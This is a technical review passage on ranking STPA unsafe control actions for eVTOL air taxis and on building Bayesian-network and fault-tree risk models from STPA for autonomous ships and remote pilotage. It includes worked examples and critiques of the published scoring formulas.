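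Kim, Lundteigen and colleagues (2020), in *Utilization of risk priority number to systems-theoretic process analysis*, reviewed the strengths and limitations of the risk priority number and adapted it to STPA, with three new criteria and four extra steps in the procedure. They tried it on a subsea gas compression system, where STPA had produced 130 UCAs and 976 loss scenarios. On their criteria, 38 of the UCAs and 258 of the scenarios were much less critical than the rest, so the team could set them aside, which still left 92 UCAs and 718 scenarios. Koivisto mentions a similar attempt by Berger and colleagues in 2024 on the feedwater system of another Finnish nuclear plant, Olkiluoto, and describes this kind of ranking as crude.

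Zikrullah's 2018 master's thesis, *Prioritization Approach for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (PA-STPA)*, added a scoring stage to each step of STPA and compared the result with ordinary STPA on a subsea system. The scored version was more efficient, but it could screen out high-risk scenarios, depending on the criteria for dropping a UCA. This risk seems greatest when a team drops UCAs before the fourth step, because it then never looks for the causes that might have led it to keep them.

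### The air-taxi scheme

A group at the University of Warwick built a more elaborate scheme for the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). They applied it to electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOLs), which are small battery-powered air taxis, on a route between London Heliport in Battersea and Silverstone Aerodrome. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (James Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the hazard analysis, which covers everything from the regulator's paperwork to the landing, and counts 317 UCAs. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the group ranked them, and mostly gives the total as 318.

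The ranking combines three factors, the first of which is severity. The group split each of five losses (harm to people, material damage, a failed mission, lost customer satisfaction and missed business goals) into four levels, giving 20 kinds of loss. Representatives of the CAA, the air traffic control provider NATS, an eVTOL maker and a vertiport company then ranked these from 20 for total fatalities down to 1 for a slightly degraded mission. Each UCA is given the value of the worst loss it could lead to.

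The second ingredient is a controller impact factor, which depends on how high the controller sits in the control structure. The regulator gets 6, NATS 5, the Battersea vertiport 4, the Silverstone aerodrome 3, the aircraft's operator 2 and its commander, the pilot, 1. El Badaoui and colleagues argue that a bad decision by the regulator can affect every vertiport, operator and pilot below it, whereas a pilot's mistake affects one flight. They multiply severity by this factor:

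$$\text{severity-impact} = \text{severity} \times \text{controller factor}$$

The third is expert judgement. Experts rate each UCA from 1 to 3 on operational disruption, criticality, difficulty of detection and effect on other stakeholders. They also enter a 1 if existing regulations don't cover the UCA and it is likely to occur, or a 0 if regulations cover it and it is unlikely. (An expert who thinks that a UCA is unregulated but unlikely has no correct answer to give.) The analysts rescale each factor to run from 0 to 1 and add the five up:

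$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{f_i - \min f_i}{\max f_i - \min f_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the UCA's rating on factor $i$, and the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest ratings any UCA on the list received. A computer then varies the ratings at random 1,000 times, re-ranks the list each time and turns each UCA's ranks into a final expert score. A low score means high priority because the score is based on positions in the list.

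Finally, the analysts place each UCA in a matrix with severity-impact on one axis and the expert score on the other. The expert score is inverted so that high means urgent. Colours mark five priority levels. Of the 317 UCAs, 110 fell into the top two levels, and the analysts searched for loss scenarios only for those.

El Badaoui and colleagues published the ratings of ten UCAs. All figures in the table below are theirs except the expert total, which is the sum $S$ calculated from those ratings on the assumption that the 1-to-3 factors use their full range.

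| UCA | Severity | Controller factor | Severity-impact | Expert total | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator restricts airspace too late | 20 | 6 | 120 | 4.0 | 59.4 |
| NATS gives a wrong clearance when aircraft are in conflict | 20 | 5 | 100 | 4.5 | 29.9 |
| Vertiport issues a wrong pilot training request | 20 | 4 | 80 | 4.5 | 29.8 |
| Aerodrome does not hold aircraft outside a full area | 20 | 3 | 60 | 4.5 | 29.9 |
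| Operator gets mass and balance wrong | 20 | 2 | 40 | 4.0 | 59.0 |
| Commander requests landing too late in low visibility | 20 | 1 | 20 | 4.0 | 59.5 |
| Regulator issues a certificate of authorisation too late | 12 | 6 | 72 | 2.5 | 208.7 |
| NATS sends a letter of agreement too late | 12 | 5 | 60 | 2.5 | 208.3 |
| Vertiport gives boarding passengers no safety instructions | 7 | 4 | 28 | 1.5 | 266.8 |
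| Regulator approves a scheduled flight too late | 4 | 6 | 24 | 2.5 | 208.8 |

### Severity and rank in the hierarchy

Minor injury has a severity of 10, lower than a "serious" loss of customer satisfaction at 12 or a complete loss at 16. Every value from 11 to 17 is for a loss of equipment, mission, customers or business. This is defensible, since a bruised passenger may matter less than a wrecked aircraft, but the same project's original list ranked all loss of life or injury first and customer satisfaction fourth. Anyone reading "severity" on the final matrix would probably assume that it still follows that order.

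The bigger difficulty is that the formula multiplies ranks, which give the order of items but not how much more one matters than another. Stakeholders ranked 20 losses, and analysts ranked six controllers. The formula weights total fatalities only 11 per cent more than serious injuries (20 against 18), but it weights the regulator six times as much as the pilot. As a result, a late flight approval that spoils part of a mission scores 24, while a pilot's late landing request in poor visibility, with lives at stake, scores 20.

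That order depends on the numbers used as labels. If the group had numbered its controllers from 11 to 16, keeping them in the same order, the late approval would get 4 × 16 = 64 and the late landing request 20 × 11 = 220. Multiplying ranks orders two UCAs reliably only when one is at least as bad as the other on both factors. In 19 of the 45 pairs among these ten UCAs, one UCA has the higher severity and the other has the higher controller factor, so different labels could reverse their order.

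The labels changed within the project. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues, 2025) gives the wrong clearance by NATS a severity-impact of 140, up from 100 in the first paper. Severity can't exceed 20, so NATS's label must have risen from 5 to at least 7. It probably rose because the full study has more controllers than the simplified diagram in the first paper, even though NATS had become no more dangerous. El Badaoui and colleagues accept that one factor per controller may misrepresent particular commands, and suggest rating each command separately in future.

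A UCA's severity also depends on which losses the analysts link to it. They linked the missing safety instructions at the vertiport only to customers and business, which gives a severity of 7. James Elizebeth and colleagues link a very similar UCA, in which the operator gives no safety briefing and the aircraft meets turbulence, to loss of life or injury. A passenger who gets no safety instructions at the vertiport could presumably be hurt too.

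The expert ratings then count some of the same things again. Criticality overlaps with severity, and both operational disruption and effect on other stakeholders overlap with the controller factor. UCAs high in the hierarchy therefore tend to score higher on both axes of the matrix.

The rescaling formula makes a UCA's score depend on which other UCAs are on the list. In an example from El Badaoui and colleagues, two of three UCAs tie at 3.5. One of the tied pair has a criticality of 2, the lowest on the list, so it gets 0 for criticality. If an analyst adds a trivial fourth UCA with a criticality of 1, the 2 is now halfway up the scale and gets 0.5. The tied UCA with a criticality of 2 then moves into the lead with 4.0, although its own ratings haven't changed. A team can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance.

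### What the Monte Carlo simulation adds

James Elizebeth and colleagues report that individual experts gave considerably different values to the same UCA. In one example from El Badaoui and colleagues, two experts ranked the overcrowded holding area and the faulty mass and balance calculation in opposite orders. The group considered having each organisation agree its ratings in a meeting, but instead chose Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with random inputs to see how much the answer varies.

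The simulation varies the ratings by much less than the expert disagreements that prompted it. In each of the 1,000 runs, the computer multiplies every rating by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1. A rating of 2 therefore stays between 1.8 and 2.2 and never becomes a 1 or a 3, though another expert might well have entered either. A 0 for the question about regulation stays at 0 in every run, even though that question is worth a full point in the total, twice as much as a one-step change in any other rating.

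In the table, UCAs with an expert total of 4.5 all score near 30, those with 4.0 near 59 and those with 2.5 near 208. The simulation reproduced the groups that simple addition gave, with some noise inside each group. The training request and the holding area have identical ratings on all five factors, so the difference between their scores, 29.77 and 29.87, can only come from the random draws.

Random noise can also be mistaken for a finding. Chen and colleagues ran the simulation twice on a list of requirements and compared the ranks. They treated requirements that kept their place as robust, and flagged two that moved by more than five places for closer investigation. But seven of the 15 requirements they list have identical expert ratings, including the two that moved and one that they call essentially fixed. The simulation puts these seven in a random order each time, so a shift of five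 or six places among them is unsurprising and gives no information about the experts' judgement.

The group reports its precision as a confidence interval for each UCA's average rank, and uses the upper end:

$$\text{upper limit} = \bar{r} + 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

$\bar{r}$ is the average rank over $N$ simulated runs and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those ranks. If $\sigma$ is 20 places, the margin is about 1.2 places with 1,000 runs and 0.12 with 100,000. The interval measures how precisely the simulation has estimated the average rank, so more runs can make it as narrow as anyone likes without reducing disagreement among the experts. The uncertainty in the experts' judgements matters more, and to reduce it the team would need more experts, better-informed ones, or a discussion of why they differ.

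Rank 1 is the most urgent on this scale, so adding anything to the average rank pushes a UCA down the list. El Badaoui and colleagues nevertheless call the upper limit the conservative choice for safety. Their alternative score, the average rank plus $\sigma$, pushes a UCA down further. Suppose one UCA always ranks tenth and another averages ninth with a standard deviation of 5. The second scores 14 and falls behind the first, even though it came fourth or fifth in many runs. A cautious team would subtract the margin, so that uncertainty moves a UCA up the list.

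Monte Carlo simulation can be useful here if its inputs reflect the real disagreement, most simply by picking one expert's ratings at random in each run. Suppose two experts give a UCA a total of 4.5 and two give it 2.5. A simulation around their average of 3.5 would consistently place it in the middle of the list, where none of them had put it. Picking one expert per run would put it near the top in half the runs and well down in the other half, showing the team that the four experts need to discuss their ratings. Chen and colleagues describe a better method, which is to ask experts for a lowest, most likely and highest value, such as 1, 2 and 3, but they go back to ±10 per cent in the simulation loop.

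Another option is similarity aggregation, which treats each judgement as a range and gives more weight to experts whose ranges overlap with the others'. The combined figure is steadier, but an expert who disagrees because she has seen the problem happen would get the least weight. No calculation on the ratings can correct an error that all the experts share.

### Scoring the requirements

The 110 high-priority UCAs led to 377 causal factors and 432 requirements, so the group needed a second ranking. Chen and colleagues score each requirement on four factors:

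$$R = 0.4\,T + 0.3\,L + 0.15\,t + 0.15\,c$$

$T$ is the type of measure, on a scale from A to E. A is a major design change that eliminates the cause, and E is procedures, training and signs. Between them, in order, are design changes that reduce the cause, automatic safeguards, and warnings. The scale closely resembles Leveson's ranks for the strength of controls. $L$ is 1 if regulations don't yet cover the requirement and the cause is likely, and 0 if regulations do cover it and the cause is not likely. $t$ and $c$ favour requirements that are quick and cheap to implement.

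Take the requirement that aerodrome control systems have workload management tools for peak traffic. It addresses a controller at Silverstone who is too busy to give an approaching aircraft its transponder setting in time. The experts rated it as an automatic safeguard (type C), not covered by regulations, with moderate effort and medium cost. Chen and colleagues do not give numerical values for the types or costs. If every factor runs evenly from 0 to 1, then:

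$$R = 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

The choice of scale matters as much as the weights. Suppose the software instead uses 1 to 5 for the type and 1 to 3 for time and cost, and keeps 0 or 1 for regulation. Compare a new warning system (type D, not covered by regulations) with an automatic safeguard that regulations already cover (type C), at equal cost and effort. On the even scale, the type and regulation terms add up to 0.4 for the warning system and 0.2 for the safeguard. On the other scale they add up to 1.1 and 1.2, so the safeguard ranks higher. A team that copies the published weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15 may not get the same ranking unless it also uses the same scales. It should also check which way each scale runs. An example in the same paper codes minor effort as 1 and significant effort as 3, which would give slower requirements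 a higher score unless the software reversed the scale.

Adding cost and safety scores together also lets speed and low cost make up for a smaller safety benefit. On the even scale, a warning system that is quick and cheap gets 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 before the regulation term. A design change that eliminates the cause but is slow and expensive also gets 0.4. It would make more sense to report the safety benefit and the cost side by side, so that whoever pays can see what is being traded.

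The requirement with the top label in the published results is that the aerodrome or vertiport must actively seek confirmation that the regulator has received its documents. It is cheap, quick and new, and the experts rated it type A, which gives a full score of 1.0. But by the scheme's definitions, asking for confirmation looks like a procedure, which is type E. Rating it type E would reduce the score to 0.6, a much larger change than a ±10 per cent variation would reveal.

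### Where the scores change direction

To combine the two rankings, the group needed one number for each UCA's priority. Chen and colleagues say that they first invert the expert score, because low means urgent, and then multiply it by severity-impact. They do not print the formula for the inversion, but all 15 rows of their results fit this one to within rounding:

$$P_{\text{UCA}} = \text{severity-impact} \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{expert score}}{100}\right)$$

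For the wrong clearance by NATS, for example, the formula gives 140 × (1 − 0.2986) = 98.20, which matches the published value. The formula treats the expert score as a percentage, but the score is a position on a list of more than 300 UCAs, so any UCA the experts placed below about hundredth gets a priority of zero, whatever its severity. One UCA with a severity-impact of 160 and an expert score of 162.39 has a published priority of 0.00. So does a UCA with a severity-impact of 140, in which an aircraft is holding in the air with its battery nearly empty and NATS clears it to proceed too late.

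In the first paper, El Badaoui and colleagues instead invert each expert score by subtracting it from the largest on the list, so only the UCA in last place gets zero. Their matrix puts both of these UCAs in the highest column for severity-impact and the middle row for expert judgement. Switching to the second paper's rule can also reverse the order of two UCAs. With 266.84, its largest expert score, the first paper's rule would give the UCA with 160 and 162.39 a product of about 16,700, and the late transponder setting, with 60 and 29.79, about 14,200. The second paper gives them 0 and 42.12. The zeros also seem inconsistent with the selection, because the group had kept only UCAs in the top two levels of the first matrix.

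A cut-off at 100 makes the result very sensitive to single answers. If an expert changes the answer on regulation from 1 to 0, the total drops by one point. Judging by how the published scores cluster, a drop from 4.5 to 3.5 would probably raise the expert score from about 30 to about 98. For a severity-impact of 140, the priority would then fall from 98 to about 3.

The last step also combines two scores that run in opposite directions. The printed equation multiplies the UCA's priority, where higher means more serious, by the requirement score, which Chen and colleagues define here as the average rank plus $\sigma$, where lower is better. Suppose a requirement ranked 2nd addresses a UCA with priority 149, and a requirement ranked 10th addresses one with priority 42. The products are 298 and 420. Putting the largest product first would favour the weaker requirement for the less serious UCA,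 while putting the smallest first would place a requirement for a UCA with a priority of zero ahead of both.

The equation would work if $P_{\text{UCA}}$ stood for the labels P1 to P5, for which Chen and colleagues also use that symbol. P1 is the most urgent, so a low number would then be better in both factors. However, their results use the calculated priorities. The final labels look sensible at the extremes, with the requirement that is best on both counts at the top, so the software may well reverse the score before using it. An implementation based on the printed equation would not include that reversal.

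The colour bands also need care because the group scales them to the data, with each level covering a share of the current list's range. If the team fixes and removes its worst UCAs, others move up a level without becoming more dangerous, and even a very safe system will have UCAs at the top level. Small differences can decide a label too. Two requirements with identical ratings, for UCAs with priorities of 1.26 and 1.17, ended up in the fourth and fifth levels. A third with the same ratings, for the UCA with a priority of 98.20, was also in the fourth level.

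### What the ranking achieved

The project worked this way because air taxis have too little accident history to support the usual estimates of likelihood, and because the regulator needed results quickly. The 110 UCAs that went forward produced 432 requirements, about 3.9 each. At the same rate, the other 207 would have added roughly 800 more. El Badaoui and colleagues say that the stakeholders found the matrix valuable for communication and early decisions, but do not claim that the method is perfect.

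After merging duplicates, James Elizebeth and colleagues had 124 high-priority requirements, and experts found that existing aviation rules and procedures did not cover 56 of them. Of these gaps, 27 also affect helicopters flying today. One is that NATS needs a way to monitor aircraft and issue alerts when their position, altitude or speed is not as expected. The findings went into CAP3141, a CAA publication on the risks of eVTOL operations, and the CAA plans to consider them in its rulemaking.

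Those gaps came from the STPA analysis, however, and the analysts used the ranking only to choose where to look. Nobody has searched the 207 lower-ranked UCAs for loss scenarios, so it is unknown whether they involve gaps as serious as the 56. The team could check with little effort by analysing a random 20 of them. If several turned out to matter, the team would need to rethink the ranking.

The regulator's purpose also shaped what "high priority" means. A requirement that NATS keep accurate, real-time data on all traffic, to prevent mid-air collisions, ranked in the fourth of five levels. The experts had rated it type E, which lowered its score by 0.4 on the even scale, and as already covered by regulations, which lowered it by another 0.3. An agency looking for new rules to write can reasonably mark down requirements that regulations already cover, but the same list would mislead an operator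 deciding which safeguards to check before a flight.

### Ranking the commands of a learned controller

In the air-taxi case, James Elizebeth and colleagues assumed a pilot on board and no autonomous flight, and treated the aircraft as a black box. The controllers they ranked were people and organisations, so the case did not test the scheme on a learned controller.

The scheme would probably rank a learned controller's UCAs too low if it were applied unchanged. A network that flies a drone or brakes a car is the lowest controller in the control structure, like the pilot in the air-taxi diagram, so it would get a controller factor of 1. A fatal swerve by the drone would have a severity-impact of 20, which is lower than the score for a late approval by the regulator. The argument that low-level mistakes affect only one flight is also weaker for a network, because every drone in the fleet may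 run the same network and make the same mistake. A factor based on how many machines a faulty command could affect would fit better.

Expert ratings are also less well founded for neural networks. An air traffic controller has seen late clearances and can describe how they are detected. Few people have comparable experience of how a particular network behaves in a gust, and that experience may no longer apply after the network is retrained.

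A team with a simulator can replace some expert opinion with a quick test. Suppose a learned controller has 30 UCAs. Running it 20 times in each UCA's context takes only 600 runs. A UCA that occurs in 10 per cent of runs has an 88 per cent chance of showing up at least once, and one that occurs in 45 per cent is practically certain to. The team can then sort the UCAs by the worst loss they lead to and, within each class of loss, by how often they occurred. This method needs no weights or multiplication of ranks, and it can't place a late approval above a fatal swerve. A UCA with a catastrophic outcome stays near the top even if it never occurred in the test, because 20 runs are too few to rule out a rare event.

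Experts would still have to rank the losses and judge the UCAs that no simulator can produce, such as a supervisor ignoring an alarm. For these UCAs, it is probably enough to record each expert's rating separately and, as with the NASA metric, check which ones stay in the top group under other labels and weights. The team can start on the ones that stay while the experts debate the rest.

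## Calculating risk from STPA results with Bayesian networks and fault trees

A team can use a ranking to decide which unsafe control actions (UCAs) to work on first, but not to estimate how likely any of them is to end in a loss. To estimate that, the team has to assign a probability to each link between cause and loss, then combine the probabilities. Leveson would object that nobody knows these probabilities for software. Even with good figures for every link, a team can get the combined probability badly wrong, because the links are rarely independent.

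Engineers mostly use two kinds of diagram for the calculation. A fault tree connects an unwanted event to its causes through gates. An OR gate passes a failure upward if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. When the inputs are independent, with probabilities $p_i$, the arithmetic is short:

$$P(\text{AND}) = \prod_i p_i \qquad\qquad P(\text{OR}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

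A Bayesian network consists of nodes joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. Each node can be in one of several states, such as good or poor visibility. A node with no arrows leading into it needs only a probability for each state. Every other node needs a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of its states for each combination of states of its direct causes, known as its parents. The probability of any complete set of states is the product of the matching table entries:

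$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Adding this up over every combination in which the hazard occurs gives the probability of the hazard.

### An invented ship in fog

Suppose an unmanned ship is sailing in fog towards an obstacle. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its sensors miss the obstacle with probability 0.02. If they miss it, the guidance software gives no avoidance command with probability 0.9. If they detect it, the command is still absent with probability 0.001. The probability of the UCA is therefore:

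$$0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.001 = 0.01898$$

A separate backup can stop the ship, and it fails with probability 0.01. If the two failures are independent, both happen with probability 0.01898 × 0.01, or about 0.00019, which is one encounter in about 5,300.

But the backup may also rely on a camera. If fog raises the backup's failure probability to 0.3, the result is 0.01898 × 0.3, or about 0.0057. This is about one encounter in 176, thirty times the earlier figure.

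The figure of 0.01 may have been correct as an average. Suppose the backup fails with probability 0.3 in fog and 0.001 in clear weather, and 3 per cent of encounters happen in fog. Its average failure probability is then 0.03 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.001, which is almost exactly 0.01. A year of tests in mixed weather would confirm it. The error is in applying that average to fog, when the ship most needs the backup.

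Averaging over the whole year doesn't remove the error either. If the sensors miss one obstacle in 1,000 in clear weather, the avoidance command is absent in about 0.24 per cent of all encounters. Multiplying this by the backup's average of 0.01 gives 0.000024. Calculating fog and clear weather separately and combining the results gives 0.00017, seven times as high, even though every average in the first calculation was right.

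To account for fog's effect on the backup in a Bayesian network, the analyst adds an arrow from fog to the backup and a second column to the backup's table. The analyst can then also reason from effects to causes. If the command was absent and the backup failed, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about 99 per cent that there was fog. A fault tree can also give the right answer if the analyst enters fog in both branches and labels it as the same event. With either diagram, someone has to identify the link first. STPA helps because a cause such as fog tends to appear in the scenarios for several commands.

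### From STPA tables to a network

Analysts usually draw Bayesian networks from expert knowledge or derive them from data. New kinds of ship have little data, and experts may have no systematic way to decide which nodes to include. Utne, Rokseth and colleagues (2020), in *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, take the nodes and arrows from an STPA analysis instead. Their example is an unmanned ship that follows a planned route under a supervisor on shore. A guidance system on board changes the route to avoid obstacles. The accident is a collision, the hazard is that the ship doesn't keep a safe distance, and the guidance system has four UCAs. The conversion takes five steps:

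1. The hazard becomes the end node, and each UCA becomes a node with an arrow leading to it. Utne and colleagues follow UCA-1, in which the guidance system issues a new route that would bring an obstacle inside the ship's safety zone.
2. Each loss scenario becomes a node for whatever goes wrong in it. In one scenario, the ship takes an iceberg for a cargo ship and expects it to give way, so "obstacle classification" becomes a node.
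3. The causes of each scenario become input nodes, such as visibility, traffic density and the ship's speed.
4. The analysts define the states of every node and fill in the tables.
5. They decide which nodes the ship can measure while it sails, and how often to update them.

The second step takes some judgement. UCA-1 has seven scenarios, but only five of their nodes lead directly to it. The other two, misclassifying an obstacle and misjudging its speed and heading, can cause UCA-1 only by making the ship mispredict what the obstacle will do, so they lead to the prediction node.

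In UCA-2, the guidance system issues a safe route but the ship doesn't follow it. Under the *STPA Handbook*, this would be a loss scenario rather than a UCA, because the command was right. Including it in a risk calculation is still useful, since adding up the risk from wrong commands alone would miss such cases.

The fourth step is hard because it requires so many probabilities. Utne and colleagues suggest six types of obstacle, three levels of traffic density, three kinds of traffic situation and so on. If the prediction node keeps every parent in their tables, it has 8,748 combinations of parent states. For each combination, someone has to supply the probabilities of a correct, an imprecise and an incorrect prediction. Utne and colleagues leave these probabilities outside the scope of their study and do no validation or sensitivity analysis. The study therefore shows that analysts can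 turn an STPA analysis into a network, but it gives no estimate of the ship's risk.

In this network's tables, visibility affects how well the ship classifies an obstacle and estimates its movement, but not whether it detects the obstacle in time. That may be right for radar in fog, but it would be wrong for a camera. Fog also appears in two nodes, as low visibility and as one of five states of the weather. Unless the analysts link those nodes, the calculation will include cases that combine dense fog with good weather.

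### A ship that acts on its own risk estimate

Utne and colleagues wanted the ship's control system to use the network during a voyage. Johansen and Utne (2022), in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, built a controller that does this. It updates the calculated risk as conditions change, weighs it against operating costs, and then chooses the ship's active machinery system, control mode and target speed. They report that, in a case study, the controller found the optimum combination of the three and kept safe control of the ship along a route in changing conditions.

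The optimum depends on the risk model and the costs, however. A simple rule of this kind, though not necessarily the one they used, would be:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \big[\, C(a) + P(\text{loss} \mid a, z) \times L \,\big]$$

Here $a$ is a choice of machinery, mode and speed, $z$ is the present conditions, $C$ is the operating cost and $L$ is the cost of a loss. Suppose one leg of a voyage costs €1,000 at high speed and €1,300 at low speed, and a collision would cost €20 million. If the network gives collision probabilities of 1 in 100,000 at high speed and 1 in a million at low speed, the expected collision costs are €200 and €20. High speed then has the lower total cost, at €1,200 against €1,320. If the network has missed a shared cause and both probabilities are actually thirty times higher, the totals are €7,000 and €1,900, and the ship should slow down. An error that multiplies both probabilities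 equally would not change the choice if the controller compared only risks, but it can when the controller also considers operating cost.

Official risk limits don't replace such a price. The International Maritime Organization proposes limiting a crew member's risk of death on a new ship to 1 in 10,000 per year. Utne and colleagues point out that this kind of limit gives little information about the risk at a particular moment, so the ship can't use it directly to decide whether to slow down in the next ten minutes.

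Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, combined the risk network with electronic navigational charts. They tested the controller using data from a real ship and compared its behaviour with that of a conventional crewed ship on two coastal routes. The controller's speed and manoeuvring were similar to the crew's. The researchers also checked the control system against safety and performance requirements by formal verification, using temporal logic, a precise language for stating what must hold over time, and Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate results between tested points and the uncertainty of those estimates.

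The comparison with the crew is good evidence that the controller behaves sensibly in ordinary conditions, but weak evidence that the network's probabilities are correct. If its collision risks were all ten times too low, the controller might well select the same speeds on a quiet day, and two routes are far too few for accident counts to show the error. Formal verification is probably more useful for a safety case, because it tests the controller's behaviour against stated requirements.

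*Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), a doctoral thesis that brings these studies together, argues that existing ship controllers are very good at optimising efficiency and cost but often can't assess safety. That seems a fair reason to add a risk model, even if its absolute risk estimates are inaccurate, as long as something else enforces the constraints that must always hold.

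### Turning constraints into penalties

*Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) describes how to turn the safety constraints from STPA into an optimisation problem without using a Bayesian network. The ship's controller solves the problem by model predictive control. It simulates possible moves over a short period ahead, picks the sequence that minimises the objective function, carries out the first step and repeats the process.

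Take the constraint that the ship must stay a minimum distance from the shore. The method defines the slack $s$ as the actual distance minus the required distance, and adds a penalty to the cost of the route:

$$\text{penalty} = \mu \, e^{-\zeta s}$$

The constants $\mu$ and $\zeta$ set how large the penalty is and how fast it grows. With invented values of 100 and 0.05 per metre, the penalty is 37 when the ship has 20 metres to spare, 100 at the limit and 272 when it is 20 metres too close.

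The researchers base these constants roughly on risk priority numbers. Grounding in wind gets 9 × 6 × 4 = 216, grounding without wind 9 × 4 × 3 = 108, and entering an extra safety margin 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. They then tune the constants in simulation until the ship behaves well, and acknowledge that the tuned values may no longer closely match the ratings. Their "risk" is therefore a penalty in the controller's cost function, not a probability.

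The optimiser sets hard limits on the ship's propulsion and steering commands, but only penalises coming too close to the shore. As in a weighted composite, a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh that penalty. Operators on shore set a maximum risk level, and the design assumes that the ship will take emergency measures or hand over control when the risk exceeds it. A hard minimum distance would follow the STPA analysis more closely, but the optimiser might then sometimes find no permitted route.

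The printed wind term needs checking before anyone reuses it, because neither reading of "direction" gives a result that looks intended. The term multiplies the distance to the shore by the wind speed and by how closely the wind's direction matches the direction of the shore. If "direction" means where the wind is blowing to, a stronger wind towards the shore reduces the penalty. If it means where the wind comes from, the penalty stops depending on distance whenever the wind blows towards the shore.

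The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated ship near a coast. They included wind but left out waves, currents and other moving vessels, so the simulations provide no evidence about collisions between ships.

### A network with every table filled in

*Risk analysis methodology using STPA-based Bayesian network* (Basnet, BahooToroody and colleagues, 2023) goes further than the 2020 framework by supplying all the probabilities. It studies remote pilotage in Finland, in which a pilot guides a ship's crew through congested water from shore instead of going on board. The controllers are people. The STPA found seven losses, three hazards, 23 UCAs and 279 loss scenarios.

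They grouped the scenarios into 33 causal factors. A failed data connection therefore has a single node even if it appears in many scenarios, so the network handles that kind of shared cause correctly. They also put accidents and incidents between the hazards and the losses, because they found very few records that linked hazards directly to losses. The network has five layers, from causal factors through UCAs, hazards and accidents to losses.

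An event with 20 yes-or-no parents has over a million combinations of parent states. Basnet and colleagues avoid filling in such tables with a shortcut called a noisy-OR gate. For each cause, the analyst gives only the probability $p_i$ that this cause would produce the effect by itself. If the causes act independently, the rest follows:

$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1 - p_0) \prod_{i\,\in\,\text{causes present}} (1 - p_i)$$

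Basnet and colleagues report that this reduced the network's table entries from about 4.2 million to 354. The term $p_0$, called the leak, is the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. They set it to zero for simplicity, which assumes that the STPA analysis missed no causes. A team could try a few positive values to see how much the result changes.

The probabilities came from several places:

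| Probability | Source |
|---|---|
| Equipment failures | One year of incident reports from Finnpilot, the state pilotage company |
| Hazard leads to accident | The same year of incident reports |
| Accident leads to loss | Finnish accident investigations, 2009 to 2021 |
| Causes new to remote pilotage | Expert ratings, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10 |
| Cause leads to UCA, and UCA leads to hazard | Set to certain |

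The network gives a probability of 0.221 for a collision or contact, 0.172 for damage to the ship and 0.014 for loss of life. The inputs are frequencies per pilotage, so the results should be too. That would mean more than one remote pilotage in five ends in a collision or contact, and about one in 72 in loss of life. Those rates are not credible for a service that anyone would consider licensing. Basnet and colleagues mostly use the figures to decide which losses need attention first, which is safer.

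The numbers are probably so high for several reasons. The lowest rating on the expert scale is 1 in 500. If 20 independent causes all got that rating, at least one would occur on 4 per cent of pilotages, and at 1 in 100 each, at least one would occur on 18 per cent. The network also treats every cause as certain to produce its UCA and every UCA as certain to produce its hazard. In one original scenario, the pilot fails to send the pilotage plan because of stress, but after the scenarios are grouped, the node is just "stress". In the network, whenever the pilot is stressed, the plan is missing and every other UCA linked to stress happens too.

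The incident records add another bias. The network puts the chance that the ship gets too close to something at 0.407 and the chance that this leads to a collision or contact at 0.544, which multiply to give the 0.221. The second figure comes from reported events. Crews are presumably less likely to report a close pass that ended harmlessly, and investigators concentrate on serious accidents, so the network may overstate how often a close pass leads to a collision or contact.

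The network assigns a probability of exactly zero to losing a ship, because no ship was lost in the accidents on record. Basnet and colleagues call this an anomaly. If the record held 60 relevant accidents, seeing no losses would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 5 per cent per accident. A small positive value would be better, because no later change to the causes can raise a zero.

They tested the network's sensitivity by changing each input by 10 per cent. Changing the most influential input, problems with data on the ship's movement, moved the probability of loss of life only from 0.0138 to 0.0141 or 0.0136. But neighbouring levels on the expert scale differ by a factor of two or five, so a realistic disagreement between experts would have a much larger effect. The experts agreed closely (0.956, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could all be wrong. The study rates its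 overall uncertainty as medium. There is a good case for rating it high, because the scale it uses allows that rating for either a strong simplification or a lack of reliable data.

### Choosing fixes, and the nuclear industry's fault trees

Chaal, BahooToroody and colleagues (2022), in *Towards system-theoretic risk assessment for future ships*, use an STPA-based network to choose safety measures at the design stage. They apply it to a concept for an autonomous system that cools a ship's machinery with seawater. They look for causes and fixes for every UCA before setting priorities, because a cause that looks minor at first may contribute to several UCAs. The air-taxi team, by contrast, had to choose its UCAs before looking for causes. For the cooling system, the results favoured monitoring sensor health and testing the software.

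The ship in fog shows how missing a shared cause can distort such a choice. Suppose the owner can pay for either better main sensors, which would halve the missed obstacles, or a radar for the backup, which would make the backup as reliable in fog as it is on average. If fog blinds the backup, the better sensors reduce the probability of a double failure in fog from 0.0057 to 0.0030, and the radar reduces it to 0.00019. An owner relying on the calculation that treats the backup's failures as independent of fog would see no benefit from the radar and would buy the sensors.

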